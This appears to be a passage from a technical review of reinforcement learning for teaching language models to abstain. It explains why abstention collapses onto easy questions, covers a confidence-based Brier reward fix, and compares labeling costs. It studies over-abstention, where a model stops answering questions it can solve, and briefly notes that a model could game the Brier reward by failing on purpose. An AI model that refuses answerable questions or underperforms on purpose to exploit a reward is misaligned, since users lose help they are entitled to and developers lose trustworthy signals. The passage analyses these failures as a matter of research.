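The first part of the bracket, *q* − λ(1 − *q*), is the average reward for attempting the question. The last part comes from the penalty for drifting away from the original model, where $v_0$ is the original score and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers rely on this penalty to pull the model back if training goes wrong. But the factor *P*(1 − *P*) multiplies both parts. It falls from 0.25 when the model attempts half the time to about 0.0001 when it attempts one time in 10,000, which makes the effect of the reward and the pull towards the original model both about 2,500 times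 weaker.

If a model could adjust its tendency to answer separately for each question, it wouldn't stop answering the questions it knows. But part of that tendency is common to all questions. Suppose a model gets 95% right on 300 training questions and 10% right on another 700, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer loses 1. Attempting the first group earns 270 points and attempting the second loses 560, so training lowers the shared tendency, and the model can stop answering the 300 easy questions before it learns to tell the groups apart.

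The developer may not notice that the model is answering less and less, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model replaces guessing, which was losing points, with abstaining, which earns 0.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 held-out easy questions, which the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when it had to answer. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would attempt these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and kept everything else the same, the probability stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the collapse on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradients of the reward and of the drift penalty were both practically zero.

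A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates, stayed there for about 6,000, and then recovered, although not fully. That was a single run.

GRPO adds a further problem because dividing by the standard deviation can remove the size of the penalty. If a group has one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether it lost 1 point or 9. A developer who sets the penalty λ to 9, so that the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, therefore gets the 50% cut-off of λ = 1 once the model seldom answers.

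How often this happens in ordinary training is less clear. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they limited the first word of a reply to two choices, one for answering and one for refusing. They didn't test KARL, whose exploration stage keeps the model out of the region where learning stalls. But if a model does reach full abstention, KARL's groups provide no training signal either.

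Other evidence shows that a model can recover from near-total abstention. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with the same kind of reward. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles jumped to 97% around update 80 and fell back to 10% by update 300, while it stayed above 95% on the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything by the end. At 97% abstention, about one in five groups of eight responses would still contain an attempt, so the model can learn that answering earns more reward, but at 100% no group would contain one.

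Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. At a penalty of 10 points per wrong answer, always answering at that accuracy would lose about 25 points per 100 questions, so Che and colleagues' main condition for collapse seems to hold. But the model trained with that penalty declined only 34% of the problems and got 2.75% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues kept the saved version with the best validation reward, so their result may miss a collapse at another point in the run.

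### Answering everything and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues' repair is to take "I don't know" out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The developer then hides answers with low confidence once the model is in use. During training, each reply earns

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is called the Brier score, and on average it is best to report the true success rate. If a model is right 30% of the time, a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average from this part of the reward, and a confidence of 0.9 earns only 0.43.

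With the Brier part alone, a model could earn a perfect 1 by deliberately getting the question wrong every time and reporting a confidence of 0. The term α*Y rewards right answers to prevent this, and Che and colleagues show that α has to be greater than 1. With α = 2, which they used, honest effort on the 30% question earns 1.39 on average, while deliberate failure earns 1.

The model always produces both an answer and a confidence, so none of its choices can switch off the learning signal. On the 1.5B model, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In one run, the 7B model reached 98% on the first measure and 94% on the second. A small linear classifier computed the confidence from the model's internal state, not from words in the reply, so these results don't show that a model can learn to tell users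 how sure it is.

This design removes the need for known and unknown labels, since each graded answer trains the model's confidence directly. The developer still has to choose a confidence threshold, and a threshold that suits one set of questions may not suit another, as Terven and colleagues found on Natural Questions.

Training a model to state its confidence in words also hasn't worked better in every comparison. On the mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained this way, using a similar mix of correctness and Brier rewards. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but training with abstention did better when errors were penalized, especially at high penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues' model could solve most of those problems, so it was much less likely to stop answering than Che and colleagues' models.

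### What fresh labels cost

KARL sampled 153,600 answers for its 19,200 questions. A developer using supervised fine-tuning would need 192,000 answers to probe the same questions once, at ten answers each, and 768,000 to probe them before each of four rounds of training. On-policy labels therefore require no extra sampling compared with supervised probing. The updates do take more compute, because GRPO trains on all eight answers to each question, while supervised fine-tuning trains on one reply. With answers of at most 64 tokens, as in KARL, the difference should be manageable.

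Longer replies take far more computing time. Pan and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens per reply, and their run of 20 updates took 6.7 hours on 16 graphics processors, or about 107 processor-hours. That run sampled about 10,000 answers, while their supervised baseline, R-Tuning, used about 168,000 to make its labels, or 256 for each of the same 656 questions.

A developer using supervised training can also get fairly fresh labels without probing any question twice. If training goes through the data once, the developer can divide the questions into four parts, probe the model on the first part, train on it, probe the updated model on the second part, and so on. The total is still 192,000 answers. From the second part onwards, the probing prompt has to require an answer. Requiring an answer is an advantage over KARL, whose groups include the model's refusals.

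KARL, TruthRL, TIAR and REIN all compare reinforcement learning with supervised tuning on labels from a single probe, so none of them tests whether it would beat supervised tuning on labels refreshed in this way. Because reinforcement learning can't reward abstentions that a model never produces, a developer could begin with one or two supervised rounds and switch to on-policy labels once the model abstains and answers often enough for the groups to contain both.
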